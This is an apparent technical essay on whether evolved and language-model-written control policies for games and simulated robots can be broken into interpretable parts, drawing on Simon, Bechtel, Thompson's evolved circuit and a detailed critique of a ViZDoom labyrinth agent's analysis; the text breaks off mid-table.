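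Simulated robots allow a fairer comparison than Atari games, because their controllers usually receive a short list of joint angles and speeds instead of an image. In *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024) evolved graph-based programs to control eight robots in MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator. The programs were competitive with leading reinforcement learning methods, and the competitive ones still tended to be small. This is better evidence than the Atari results that a small program can do a network's job, at least when the inputs are already few and meaningful.

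### Programs written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to write policies. The model writes a program, the software runs it in the game, and the model revises the code based on the result. Such programs have named variables and comments, and the purpose of their rules is usually obvious, which is rarely true of evolved arithmetic.

*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with evolution in a method called MLES. It keeps a population of 16 Python programs, each with a short description of its strategy, a score and a picture of how it behaved. The language model uses the code and the picture to identify what went wrong and write a new version. It can also combine ideas from several programs or try a completely different strategy. The best programs survive,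 as in ordinary genetic programming.

Hu and colleagues compared MLES with DQN and with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method, and allowed all three the same number of attempts. In Car Racing, where the controller sees an image of the track, MLES averaged 96.4 out of 100 on test tracks, PPO 94.5 and DQN 71.7. In Lunar Lander, where the controller has to land a spacecraft, MLES averaged 0.82, PPO 0.85 and DQN 0.51. The programs therefore performed about as well as the PPO networks, but MLES had a head start because it began with a working, if poor, program. Without that program, its score on the training landings fell from 1.09 to 0.67 with the same language model, while a newer model reached 1.01.

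*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) reports programs that scored close to deep agents in three Atari games. The programs scored 21 in Pong, 353 in Breakout and 1,200 in Space Invaders, compared with 20, 302 and 1,383 for DQN. But the programs received the position, size and speed of every object, while DQN had to work from pixels. The best Pong program has 131 lines, not counting the software that finds the ball. A fairer comparison would be with a network that receives the same object data. With eight inputs, 16 hidden units and three outputs, it would have only 176 weights, though it is an open question whether such a small network would play as well.

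*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a program that scored 864 points in Breakout, the highest possible score. An early version scored 387 because it kept returning the ball along the same path without hitting any more bricks. The agent added a rule to aim up to 12 pixels to one side after 1,024 steps without a reward. It's easy to see what this rule does and why it is there. The program first read the ball's position from the console's memory, but the agent later replaced this with code that finds the ball on the screen. The final version therefore meets the condition of equal inputs, although the agent worked out the strategy using the easier input from memory.

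Weng also ran the coding agent on 57 Atari games without human help. After about ten million steps, programs that read the screen had a median score of 81 per cent of human level, compared with about 90 per cent for two versions of PPO. PPO was much stronger in several games, including Atlantis and Road Runner. In Montezuma's Revenge, one program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed sequence of 86 compound moves. Such a program is easy to read, but it doesn't respond to what happens in the game.

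A program can also be readable without being simple. Weng's controller for Ant, a four-legged MuJoCo robot, starts from a regular gait. At every step, it tries dozens of short corrections in a copy of the physics simulator and uses the best one. A person can understand this procedure in a minute but could not work out by hand which correction it will choose.

One way to keep programs short is to search the short ones first. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 14 games, using a small language with built-in notions such as the distance to the nearest object in a given direction. A systematic search on a laptop often did better than a coding agent alone. Letting the agent outline a program and the search fill in the gaps worked much better than either. Gumin and colleagues point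 out that starting with short programs also avoids the useless code that builds up in evolved ones.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) reports the comparison that comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Coding agents wrote controllers for 13 simulated problems in fluid dynamics, such as reducing the drag on a cylinder. The programs received the same observations, actions, rewards and amount of simulation as deep reinforcement learning. They scored higher than the best network on eight problems, equally well on two and lower on three. However, the agents also had their language models' prior knowledge of physics and control, which the networks lacked.

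One of these programs controls waves in a thin film of liquid. It calculates the average, slope, curvature and last value of the flow upstream, combines them, and responds 11 steps later, when the wave has reached the jets. The delay has a clear physical meaning, but Garnier and colleagues warn against reading the exact coefficients as a model of the liquid.

The cylinder controller's score fell from −0.12 to −0.33 when it received measurements from the whole flow instead of a few sensors. The best network, using the ordinary sensors, scored about 0. The extra information made it harder to find a good program. This suggests that short programs can replace networks most easily when someone has already chosen a few useful inputs, which is not the case with video.

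## When does a behaviour have parts?

A controller can do a deep network's job in far fewer steps and still be impossible to study one part at a time. Whether the parts can be studied separately depends on how strongly they affect one another. The social scientist Herbert Simon gave an influential account of this in the 1960s, with examples from chemistry, business firms and the heating of buildings.

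### Near-decomposability

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with those inside them. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours, but between rooms they take days.

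The following invented numbers describe two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. An entry gives the rate, in degrees per hour, at which one cubicle warms another for each degree of difference between them:

```
        A1     A2     B1     B2
A1      –      1      0      0
A2      1      –      0.01   0
B1      0      0.01   –      1
B2      0      0      1      –
```

Suppose the two cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and the two in room B at 14 and 4. After three hours, the cubicles in each room differ by about a tenth of a degree, but room A is still more than 15 degrees warmer than room B. After twelve days, the rooms are within a degree of each other.

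Simon concludes that, in general, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in aggregate. After the first few hours, room B responds to the overall temperature of room A, not to which of A's cubicles was warm at the start, so one thermometer per room is enough.

Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because how weak the links between parts must be depends on how much error an investigator will accept. Simon grants that very few conceivable systems have this property but thinks it is common in nature, partly because evolution can build complex things faster from stable subassemblies. We might not understand much of a complex system without it, because we could not remember or calculate enough of its interactions. Simon leaves open how far the world really is organised this way and how far we just fail to notice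 the systems that are not. The same doubt applies to published accounts of controllers, since researchers are more likely to describe the agents they managed to break down into parts.

A tangled program graph looks nearly decomposable if we consider only the graph itself. Programs in the same team compete on every frame, while a team affects other teams only by passing on the decision or keeping it. But teams also affect one another through the game. Suppose one team turns the agent to face a doorway and another drives it forward. If the turn stops five degrees short, the agent may hit the door frame. The driving team's success then depends on a detail of what the turning team did, so Simon's long-run condition fails even though the two teams share no programs.

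### Dividing up the task and finding the parts

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) studied how biologists work out the mechanisms of living things and described two rules of thumb. *Decomposition* means dividing what a system does into simpler tasks, and *localization* means assigning each task to a component. For example, someone might divide a labyrinth agent's behaviour into finding a wall, following it and turning at corners, and then propose that a particular team handles the corners.

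*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) gives an example from the study of language. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to one area at the front of the brain. In 1874, Carl Wernicke distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Researchers who follow this path often go on to find feedback between the components. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an integrated system, in which the components influence one another but still do different work. Even dense connections don't rule out distinct parts. For example, researchers have identified 32 visual regions in the macaque brain, with about a third of all possible connections between them, yet some regions mainly process colour and others shape or movement.

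The tasks an engineer would list in advance may also be the wrong ones. Bechtel discusses the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. A computer program might do this by measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction. In Watt's device, two arms on a spinning shaft swing outwards as the engine speeds up, and a linkage then begins to close the steam valve. No part calculates a correction. Each part still has a job, but it has to be described in terms of arms and valves instead of measurements and targets.

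Bechtel and Richardson acknowledge that their two rules assume nature divides into levels and parts, and that this assumption is sometimes false. The last part of *Discovering Complexity* deals with networks whose interesting behaviour seems to belong to the whole. But its opening chapter, *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, argues that a failed localization can be as informative as a successful one, because a crude first guess gives researchers something to correct.

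Critics disagree about how often the strategy fails. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that neuroscience already has good explanations that use neither decomposition nor localization. White (2016), in *Decomposing complexity*, thinks Bechtel and Richardson overstate the importance of feedback. White writes about biochemical pathways and thinks the important question is whether a part follows the same laws inside the system as it does alone.

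Evolved programs do well by White's standard. A program's registers start at zero, so it returns the same bid for the same frame in any team, although whether that bid wins depends on the other programs in the team.

### Measuring the interaction between two parts

One can measure how much two parts depend on each other by removing them separately and then together:

```
interaction = loss without both − (loss without A + loss without B)
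```

Suppose a policy scores 100 points. It scores 70 without part A and 80 without part B, so the separate losses are 30 and 20. The interaction is the loss from removing both parts minus the sum of the separate losses. If the policy scores 50 without both, the interaction is 50 − 50 = 0, and the parts affect the score independently. If it scores 10, the interaction is 90 − 50 = 40, perhaps because each part partly made up for the absence of the other. If it scores 70, the interaction is 30 − 50 = −20, because removing B doesn't lower the score further once A is gone. This could happen if A opens a door and B collects what is behind it.

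Removing one program at a time can miss programs that back each other up. If either of two programs can steer the agent alone, the policy may still score 100 without one of them but only 10 without both. Someone who tested only single removals would conclude that neither program matters, although their interaction is 90. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of programs grows. The best agent that Vacher and colleagues evolved has 36 programs, which gives 36 single removals and 630 pairs but nearly 69 billion possible sets.

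A nonzero interaction doesn't prove that the parts influence each other. Suppose an agent has to get through a door and then past a guard, and each of two parts doubles its chance at one of these stages. Removing one part lowers the score from 100 to 50, and removing both lowers it to 25. The two separate drops add up to 100, but the joint drop is 75, so the interaction is 75 − 100 = −25, although neither part affects how well the other works. Because the effects multiply rather than add, one should calculate the interaction from the logarithms of the scores, which gives zero.

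Chance can also produce an interaction, because the calculation combines four average scores. If each has a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 10 points. An interaction of 40 points would then be convincing, but one of 10 would not.

Removing a winning program from a team lets the program with the next-highest bid take over. The loss therefore measures how much worse the runner-up is than the removed program. If both would press the same button, the loss is zero, even if the removed program used to win on every frame.

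### Four conditions for a good breakdown

The interaction test can show that two parts are independent without giving any idea of what either does. To be useful for interpretation, a breakdown of a policy should meet four conditions:

- The parts together cover the whole behaviour.
- Each part has a job that a person can describe.
- Removing a part changes that job and little else.
- Someone who knows the parts can predict what the policy will do in new situations.

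A division can easily meet some of these conditions and not others. Dividing a game into odd and even frames covers everything the agent does, but neither half has a job of its own. A label like "handles difficult situations" sounds like a job, but it is too vague to be wrong about any particular frame.

Selective damage is good evidence that parts specialise, but weaker evidence that they work separately. Neuroscientists look for double dissociations, in which damage to one area impairs, say, reading but not speech, while damage to another impairs speech but not reading. Bechtel mentions work from 1996 in which single neural networks produced this pattern, so the pattern does not prove that the brain has two separate pathways. Bechtel replies that different regions of those networks were still doing different work.

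Prediction is probably the most demanding condition. A description based on recorded games may only summarise those games. To test the description, someone has to write down what the policy will do in a new situation before running it.

The rule that gets Weng's Breakout program out of repetitive loops does well on the last three conditions. Its purpose is obvious, the early version of the program without it could still return the ball, and a reader of the code can predict when the rule will switch on in a new game.

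### A circuit with 32 working cells

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a very small mechanism that is much harder to separate into parts. Thompson evolved an electronic circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with cells and connections that a computer can rearrange by loading a string of bits. The experiment used 100 of the chip's cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

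The evolving population had 50 such strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The circuit had no clock to time the tones, and its cells reacted within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves it had to tell apart. After 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

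To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded everything with no path to the output, which left about half of the circuit. A program then clamped randomly chosen cells, fixing their output at a constant value, and kept each clamp that did not lower performance. Only 32 cells had to remain unclamped.

Some of these 32 cells had no path to the output, so nothing in the wiring diagram suggested they were needed. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, yet clamping the cell badly damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

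Clamping any one of the cells in one corner had too small an effect for the program to detect, but clamping all of them had a noticeable effect. This may be a sum of tiny losses rather than an interaction in the sense of the test above. Either way, Thompson could not rely on automatic removal and had to spend several minutes watching an oscilloscope for occasional faults.

The circuit also depended on its physical surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved, but its output began to flicker when the chip was hotter or colder. When Thompson loaded the best string onto a different region of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent.

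A follow-up article, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, partly breaks the circuit down into three sections by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates. One section starts to oscillate after each pulse of the tone, in a way that depends on the pulse's length. The other two turn this oscillation into a steady output, and the unconnected cells seem to adjust the delays between sections. But the circuit is completely still during the pulse, and the researchers could not find out how it tracks the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked.

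The breakdown therefore covers only part of the behaviour, and nobody knows how the circuit does its most important job. The researchers could still use this partial breakdown to show that the circuit returns to the same logical state during every pulse, which makes it unlikely to fail suddenly after months of normal operation.

Thompson's circuit shows that small size does not guarantee separable parts. It has 32 working cells, fewer than the number of instructions even the simplest successful Atari champion runs per decision. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that two other researchers, Bird and Layzell, had similar trouble explaining the oscillators they evolved.

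But evolved programs avoid the worst of this problem. Thompson points out that human designers keep circuits manageable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts interact, and this experiment did neither. A tangled program graph restricts interactions, so one program cannot disturb another's arithmetic, and room temperature doesn't change a program's bid. The programs are at least real parts of the mechanism, though they may not correspond to anything an observer would call a behaviour.

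### Modules that do not match behaviours

Nolfi's experiments with an object-collecting robot are a detailed example of this mismatch. He evolved ten controllers of each network design and tested them on a real robot. Seven of the ten controllers with two competing modules per output cleared the arena without a mistake, compared with one or two for every other design. In one of the less successful designs, Nolfi had divided the work by hand, with one module for when the gripper was empty and another for when it was full.

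Nolfi then examined one of the best controllers. It used only one module for three of its outputs but switched between two for the right wheel. Both were active at times during every behaviour an observer would name, such as looking for an object, approaching it or avoiding a wall.

To see what the switching was for, Nolfi reduced the possible sensor readings to 14,400 situations, one for each combination of 180 directions, 20 distances, wall or object, and full or empty gripper. When something was within about 30 millimetres and not behind the robot, one module usually took over and turned the right wheel backwards. Otherwise, the other module drove the wheel forwards. The exact boundary between these cases also depended on whether the robot faced a wall or an object.

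Nolfi gives two reasons why the modules did not match the named behaviours. First, those behaviours overlap a great deal. A robot with an empty gripper should approach objects and avoid walls, and one with a full gripper should do the opposite, but from most positions its sensors can't distinguish a wall from an object. The right response is then the same whether it faces a wall or an object, and separate modules would have to learn it twice. Second, the controller would have to identify what was in front of it before it could choose between "approach" and "avoid". It was simpler to switch modules only where similar sensor readings required very different movements.

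The modules meet the first two conditions if their jobs are defined as wheel movements. "Reverse the right wheel when something is close ahead" is easy to describe. The breakdown fails if the jobs are meant to be searching and avoiding. Nolfi didn't disable individual modules, but since both right-wheel modules take part in everything, losing either one would probably disrupt several behaviours. So structural parts need not match behavioural ones, even in a controller that works well and has clearly separate modules. Calabretta, Nolfi and colleagues found in *Duplication of Modules Facilitates the Evolution of Functional Specialization* that copying modules during evolution helps them specialise, so the mismatch is not inevitable.

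### Complex behaviour from two wires

The imaginary vehicles in Braitenberg's 1984 book *Vehicles* have hardly any parts that could match a behaviour. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two wheels, each with its own motor. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, and more light on the sensor makes that motor's wheel turn faster.

Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the right, so that the left sensor reads 5 and the right sensor reads 8. If the wires cross, the left wheel turns at speed 8 and the right wheel at speed 5. The vehicle turns right, towards the lamp, and speeds up as it gets closer. If the wires don't cross, the speeds are swapped, and the vehicle turns away and slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg jokingly described the first vehicle as aggressive and the second as a coward.

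Someone watching the crossed vehicle among several lamps might list behaviours such as choosing a target, charging at it and changing course. The same two wires produce all of them, so it would be a mistake to look for a separate part of the mechanism behind each one. Suppose the vehicle gets 100 points for reaching a lamp. Without one wire, a wheel stops and the vehicle goes round in circles, and without both it doesn't move. Suppose also that it scores nothing with either wire or both removed. Removing both then loses 100 points, while the losses from removing each wire alone add up to 200, so the interaction is 100 − 200 = −100. Reaching the lamp depends on both wires together, so the score can't be divided into a separate contribution from each.

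Yet a person who knows the vehicle's wiring and the positions of the lamps can easily calculate its path step by step. A controller can therefore be simulatable even if none of its parts correspond to what it appears to do, as long as the person also knows its surroundings.

The Laboratorio di Robotica Autonoma e Vita Artificiale, an Italian robotics group, notes that evolved robots can discover and exploit behaviours that emerge from the interaction of controller, body and environment. One way to check for this is to change the environment but not the controller. If an agent that follows walls in a labyrinth drives in circles in an open field, and the same program wins every bid in both places, the agent has no separate part for following walls.

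## What did taking apart an evolved labyrinth navigator show?

Bayer and colleagues ran a version of this test on their own labyrinth navigator. They plotted its paths through the labyrinth, then put it in a large empty room to see which habits it kept, and used the paths to write a short description of how it moves. They had argued that deep networks make this kind of analysis harder, so their own analysis is a good check on how much the evolved programs helped.

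### The task and the scores

The labyrinth, called My Way Home, is one of the standard tasks in the shooting game ViZDoom. According to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*, the map is a series of connected rooms, each a different colour, and a green vest always lies in the same spot. The agent starts in a random room, facing a random direction, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. It gains 1 point for reaching the vest and loses 0.0001 points at every time step. An episode ends when the agent reaches the vest or after 2,100 steps.

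Bayer and colleagues count eight rooms and ten corridors in the labyrinth. The agent never starts in the corridor with the vest, which leaves 17 starting places. It sees the labyrinth in first person, in frames of 160 by 120 pixels, or 19,200 pixels in all. The corridors look alike, so a frame from inside one may not be enough to identify it. The agent also has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current frame.

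The final test used 100 starts in each of the 17 places, with random directions. The evolved champion had a mean reward of 0.561 and a median of 0.867, compared with a mean of −0.094 and a median of −0.21 for DQN. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

The scoring rule shows roughly what these numbers mean. A run that never finds the vest scores 2,100 × −0.0001 = −0.21, so DQN must have run out of time in at least half of its tests. A successful run scores between 0.79 and 1. If p is the share of successful runs and s is their average score, then:

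```
mean reward = p × s − 0.21 × (1 − p)
```

This gives the champion a success rate between 64 and 77 per cent, depending on s, and DQN a rate of 10 to 12 per cent.

The champion is slow. Its median score corresponds to about 1,330 steps, whereas *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) puts the best route from the farthest room at about 350. But the champion's mean score is above 0.5, the average at which the task counted as solved in OpenAI's Gym, a collection of test environments, according to *Exploring Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Navigation in a 3D Environment* (Brejl, Purwins and Schoenau-Fog, 2018).

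### How much of the frame the agent reads

The champions average 3.4 teams and 13.6 learners. A learner is a context program paired with either an action program or a pointer to another team. The ratio is four learners per team, the maximum that Bayer and colleagues allowed. The champions vary a lot in size, with a standard deviation of 2.8 teams.

The champion they analysed is smaller than average. Its root team has four learners. Two have their own action programs, and the other two point to the same second team. That team has four more learners, all with action programs. The whole policy therefore has eight context programs and six action programs.

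A context program reads an average of 36.2 pixels and an action program 27.6. Bayer and colleagues conclude that each program reads at most 0.2 per cent of the frame and each decision at most 0.8 per cent. The second figure seems to be four times the first, which covers the four bids in one team but leaves out the action program that runs afterwards. It also leaves out any second team. With average programs that never read the same pixel, the totals are:

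| What runs | Calculation | Pixels | Share of frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bids only | 4 × 36.2 | 144.8 | 0.75% |
| Decision through one team | 4 × 36.2 + 27.6 | 172.4 | 0.90% |
| Decision through two teams | 8 × 36.2 + 27.6 | 317.2 | 1.65% |

So the limit of 0.8 per cent is slightly too low for one full team and about half the correct figure for two. The totals would be lower if some programs read the same pixels. The error hardly affects the main point, because even 1.65 per cent, the figure for two teams, is a very small part of the frame. If its programs are of average size, the analysed champion could read at most about 2.4 per cent of the frame over all its decisions combined.

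An earlier agent for the same labyrinth was far larger. In *Scaling Tangled Program Graphs to Visual Reinforcement Learning in ViZDoom*, Smith and Heywood (2018) evolved a single policy for ten tasks, with 18 teams and 72 programs. In My Way Home, it executed an average of 17,423 instructions and read 11,225 pixels per decision, about 15 per cent of the 76,800 pixels in each frame. Bayer and colleagues describe the 11,225 pixels as just over half of the state space, but that is only true of their own smaller frame.

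The larger agent's median score in the labyrinth was 0.86, almost the same as the 2024 champion's. The small champion therefore seems to perform about as well while reading 35 to 65 times fewer pixels. The comparison is rough because the two studies ran separate tests at different resolutions. The best run by an experienced human player scored 0.982, which corresponds to about 180 steps.

### Paths through the labyrinth and an empty room

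Bayer and colleagues mapped the champion's path from each of the 100 starts per place, using colour to show time. From corridor 25, the second-to-last before the vest, the agent leaves to the north or south depending on which way it first faced. It follows a corridor wall out and stays on the same side of the next room. It uses the sides of that room to turn, then leaves either through a different corridor or through the same one along the opposite wall.

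The agent often leaves room 22 and returns to it through the western corridor. This lines it up to leave through the eastern corridor and enter corridor 23 on a course that usually leads to the vest. The agent's paths lie close together here, even though it started in many different directions.

This may explain why the champion scored particularly well from rooms 10 to 15, even though it has to pass through several other rooms to reach the vest. Bayer and colleagues had thought the opposite more likely. An agent that starts closer to the vest but on the wrong course may first have to make a detour, while one that starts farther back can join the usual route on the way.

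To separate the agent's behaviour from the effects of the labyrinth's layout, Bayer and colleagues put the agent in the middle of a square room about as large as the whole labyrinth. The room had the same wall textures as the corridors, but no exits and no vest. As they expected, the agent repeated its routine. It moved in a slow arc until it reached a wall, lined up with the wall, and then began another slow arc towards the next one.

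They then repeated the experiment with the textures of each labyrinth room. The agent moved in much the same way for every room except room 24, which lies between corridors 23 and 25. With that room's textures, it moved as if it had just entered from corridor 23 on its usual course. In the labyrinth, it normally does enter from there, because most starting places lie before room 24 on the way to the vest. A special response to this room would therefore raise the average score, even if it was sometimes wrong.

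The resulting account of the agent's behaviour is:

- From any start, the agent moves in a slow clockwise arc until it reaches a wall.
- It turns parallel to the wall and then resumes the arc. Depending on how much wall is left, it either curves away or appears to follow the wall.
- In a corner, it either turns 90 degrees and follows the next wall, or turns 180 degrees and goes back along the same one.
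- When it leaves a corridor, it alternates between arcing one way and the other.
- Room 24 is an exception.

On this account, wall following needs no mechanism of its own, because it can be the usual arc with a wall in the way.

The tests in empty rooms are the strongest part of the analysis because Bayer and colleagues changed the surroundings but not the controller, and they had an expectation that could have turned out wrong. But that expectation was fairly general, and they worked out much of their detailed account from these same rooms without testing it in another new layout. They plan to try asymmetric rooms and off-center doors, which would be suitable for such a test if someone wrote down the expected paths first.

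### How an agent without memory can alternate

Bayer and colleagues write that the agent alternates the direction of its arc "relative to the previous choice", and also alternates between its two ways of leaving a corner. This is puzzling because the agent has no memory of its previous choice and always takes the same action when given the same frame.

The explanation must be that each turn changes what the agent sees next. Suppose a robot in a corridor four metres wide veers right if the left wall is nearer and left otherwise. If it starts one metre from the left wall, it veers right until it crosses the middle. The right wall is then nearer, so it veers back left. The robot needs only its current position to choose each turn, but someone watching it alternate between right and left might conclude that it remembers its last turn.

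The labyrinth agent could work in a similar way. If it leaves a corridor along the left wall, the next room looks different than it would from the right wall, and a few pixels may be enough to tell the two views apart. After each turn, the agent would see a view that triggers the opposite turn. This alternation depends on the geometry of the labyrinth, so it might disappear if the doors were wider or off-centre.

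"It alternates" therefore describes the agent's paths, not the rule that produces them. It can't be used to predict what the agent will do if it starts in a corner, because there is no previous turn to alternate with. That prediction would require knowing which pixels determine which of the two turns the agent makes, and Bayer and colleagues do not identify them.

### Why the rules might have come out simple

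Bayer and colleagues attribute the simplicity to the limits under which they evolved the programs. The most important is that a program reads individual pixels at fixed addresses. A program that reads a pixel near the left edge of the frame can detect the vest only when the vest covers that pixel, and it would need many more pixels to find the vest anywhere in view. A convolutional network can respond to the vest wherever it appears. A nearby wall is easier for a program to detect because it fills so much of the frame that a few fixed pixels are often enough. Evolution under these conditions should favour rules about walls over rules about finding objects.

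The programs also have only the four basic arithmetic operations, and the graphs have to stay small. Finally, evolution ranks agents by their average reward over whole episodes, so a long detour through room 22 counts as a success if it leads to the vest more than a thousand steps later. Bayer and colleagues contrast this with DQN, which tends to head straight for the vest when it is in sight but has no good way of searching for it otherwise.

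Bayer's master's thesis from the same research group, *Evaluating Simple Reactive Agents in Visual Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, supports part of this argument. Bayer compared tangled program graphs with DQN on the labyrinth and on an aiming task in which the agent can see everything it needs. Tangled program graphs did well in the labyrinth but relatively poorly at aiming, and DQN did the reverse. One would expect this if fixed pixels are good enough for walls but not for targets that can appear in different places. The result also suggests that the same limits that favour simple rules make some other tasks harder.

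This explanation for the champion's simplicity is plausible but still a hypothesis, because Bayer and colleagues did not vary the limits one at a time. They could have given some populations image-processing operations, or allowed larger graphs, and checked whether the behaviour became more complicated. Comparing the champion with the much larger 2018 agent can't settle the question, because that agent had to learn ten tasks, saw larger frames and could use programs of up to 1,024 instructions. Any of these differences could explain why it read so many more pixels.

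### The same method applied to networks

The path analysis does not require an agent made of programs. When Bayer and colleagues released DQN in the empty room, it wandered until it reached a wall and then stayed close to it. This description divides DQN's behaviour into two parts, and it took no more effort to produce than the one for the evolved champion.

Brejl and colleagues did something similar with a deep network with memory. They trained it in the same labyrinth for two million steps, and it failed to reach the vest. From a video, they judged that it had learned to find doors and pass through corridors, and that it seemed to be heading for a corner near the vest instead of the vest. These informal observations of one agent describe its habits in the same kind of language. *DRLViz* (2019) presents a tool for studying a deep network's decisions in ViZDoom, which also uses the agent's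 position on a map.

The comparison with DQN therefore shows only that the evolved controller learned the task and DQN did not. Bayer and colleagues included DQN to show how hard the labyrinth is for an agent without memory, which it does reasonably well. The comparison can't show that evolved programs are easier to take apart, because DQN produced no successful behaviour to compare with the champion's.

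A suitable network probably existed already. Bayer and colleagues write that deep learning can solve the labyrinth only with a suitable form of memory, and one of their examples is the method in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018). That method stores past observations, but only to calculate an extra reward for exploring during training. The policy is a convolutional network without recurrent memory that chooses its actions from the current observation. It reached the vest in 100 per cent of runs, both from random starting places and from fixed ones far away.

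Savinov and colleagues call the version with random starts easy for standard methods, because some starts are close enough for the agent to stumble on the vest. Their network had the same three movements and time limit as the evolved champion. But it picks its actions at random according to learned probabilities, which may matter because this can free an agent from a loop where a fixed rule would get stuck. Still, plotting this network's paths and releasing it in the empty rooms would give a much fairer comparison. It might have a routine that is just as easy to describe, or it might take a different short route from every room.

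### From movements to programs

Bayer and colleagues hypothesized that each program would describe a very simple piece of a path, and that the pieces together would be enough for the whole labyrinth. Their analysis supports the idea that the agent's behaviour consists of a few simple pieces, but it doesn't test whether different programs produce them.

They did not record which program won at each step, so the slow arc, the alignment with walls and the turns in corners could come from three different learners or from one. One learner could be enough because its action program can choose any of the three movements. The exception for room 24 is the most promising place to look for a specialised program, because the agent responds differently to a change of texture alone in that room. But the same learners might win there as everywhere else and only produce different numbers.

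The easiest way to check whether the structural and behavioural parts match would be to log which program wins. Bayer and colleagues could then colour the paths by winning program instead of by time. If the colour changed wherever the agent reached a wall, the two parts would match there. Vacher and colleagues later recorded which program wins at which obstacle for their two-legged runner.

The next step would be ablation, and this champion is small enough to test the removal of every learner and every pair of learners. Its eight learners allow eight single removals and 28 pairs, so repeating the full test of 1,700 starts for each would take 61,200 episodes. This would also reveal any hitchhikers still in the champion. If removing one learner stopped the agent from turning in corners but left its arcs intact, that would be good evidence that the learner has a distinct role.

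Without these tests, the account meets only some of the requirements for a good breakdown. A person can describe what the pieces do, and together they cover most of the behaviour, though Bayer and colleagues acknowledge that the basic routine of arcs and walls needs extra rules for corners and corridor exits. The account also gives a rough idea of what the agent will do in a new room. But nobody has shown that one piece can be removed while the others keep working.

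The account also covers only one of the five champions. The other four may have found the same routine, which would suggest that the labyrinth and the limits on the programs favour it. Or they may move quite differently, especially since some of them must be much larger than the one Bayer and colleagues chose.

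## Can the evolved programs themselves be read?

Vacher and colleagues printed the formulas that choose between the parts of their two-legged runner's controller, and reported which formula wins at each obstacle. This was not done for the labyrinth champion. The formulas are short and have named inputs, so this controller should be about as readable as evolved programs get.

### The runner's two teams

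The runner meets five obstacles, which Vacher and colleagues call Wall, Down (a low tunnel), Maze (a drop, a stretch to cover backwards and a slope), Jump and Stairs. The controller receives 19 numbers, and the six formulas use six of them: the angles of the back shin, front shin and front foot, the forward speed of the front tip, the number of the current obstacle, and the distance to its centre. With the constants rounded, the formulas are:

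```
Root team
  p0 = tan(−0.752 × (obstacle + front shin))                → A0
  p1 = −7.195 × cos(−0.115 × speed)
       − 6.002 × front foot / obstacle                      → A1
  p2 = −0.064 × log(−0.416 × sin(−0.856 × front shin))      → second team

Second team
  p3 = tan(0.727 × (back shin − tan(obstacle)))             → A2
  p4 = tan(0.727 × (tan(0.584 × cos(−0.720 × distance))
       + tan(obstacle)))                                    → A3
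  p5 = sin(0.065 × cos(distance))                           → A4
```

The arrows show where the decision goes if that program wins. A0 to A4 are the action nodes.

According to Vacher and colleagues, p0 wins at Jump and Stairs, p1 at Wall, and p2 at Down and Maze. In the second team, p4 wins at Maze. At Down, p3 and p4 alternate every two to four steps while the runner is far from the centre of the tunnel, and p5 mostly wins near the centre.

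### Working out the bids by hand

Vacher and colleagues do not state which number represents which obstacle. The obvious guess is 0 to 4 in the order they list them (Wall, Down, Maze, Jump, Stairs). With that numbering and a front shin angle of zero, p0 bids about −0.94 at Down, −14.9 at Maze, 1.22 at Jump and 0.13 at Stairs. They do not publish any bids, so these values and the ones below come from working through their formulas by hand with invented joint angles.

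The guess contradicts the published account. As expected, p0 bids high at Jump and Stairs and low at Down and Maze, but its bid at Maze changes with the angle of the front shin. At 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, p0 bids 6.25 at Maze and p2 only 0.14, so the runner would use the node for jumps and stairs in the maze. The second team doesn't fit either, since p4 would bid −2.0 at the centre of the maze and lose to p5.

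It works better to calculate the bids for each number first and match them to the obstacles afterwards. Here the front shin is at 0.3 radians, the front foot at −0.1, and the speed is zero:

| Obstacle number | p0 | p1 | p2 | Decision goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.23 | ∞ | 0.14 | A1 |
| 1 | −1.48 | −6.59 | 0.14 | second team |
| 2 | 6.25 | −6.89 | 0.14 | A0 |
| 3 | 0.78 | −6.99 | 0.14 | A0 |
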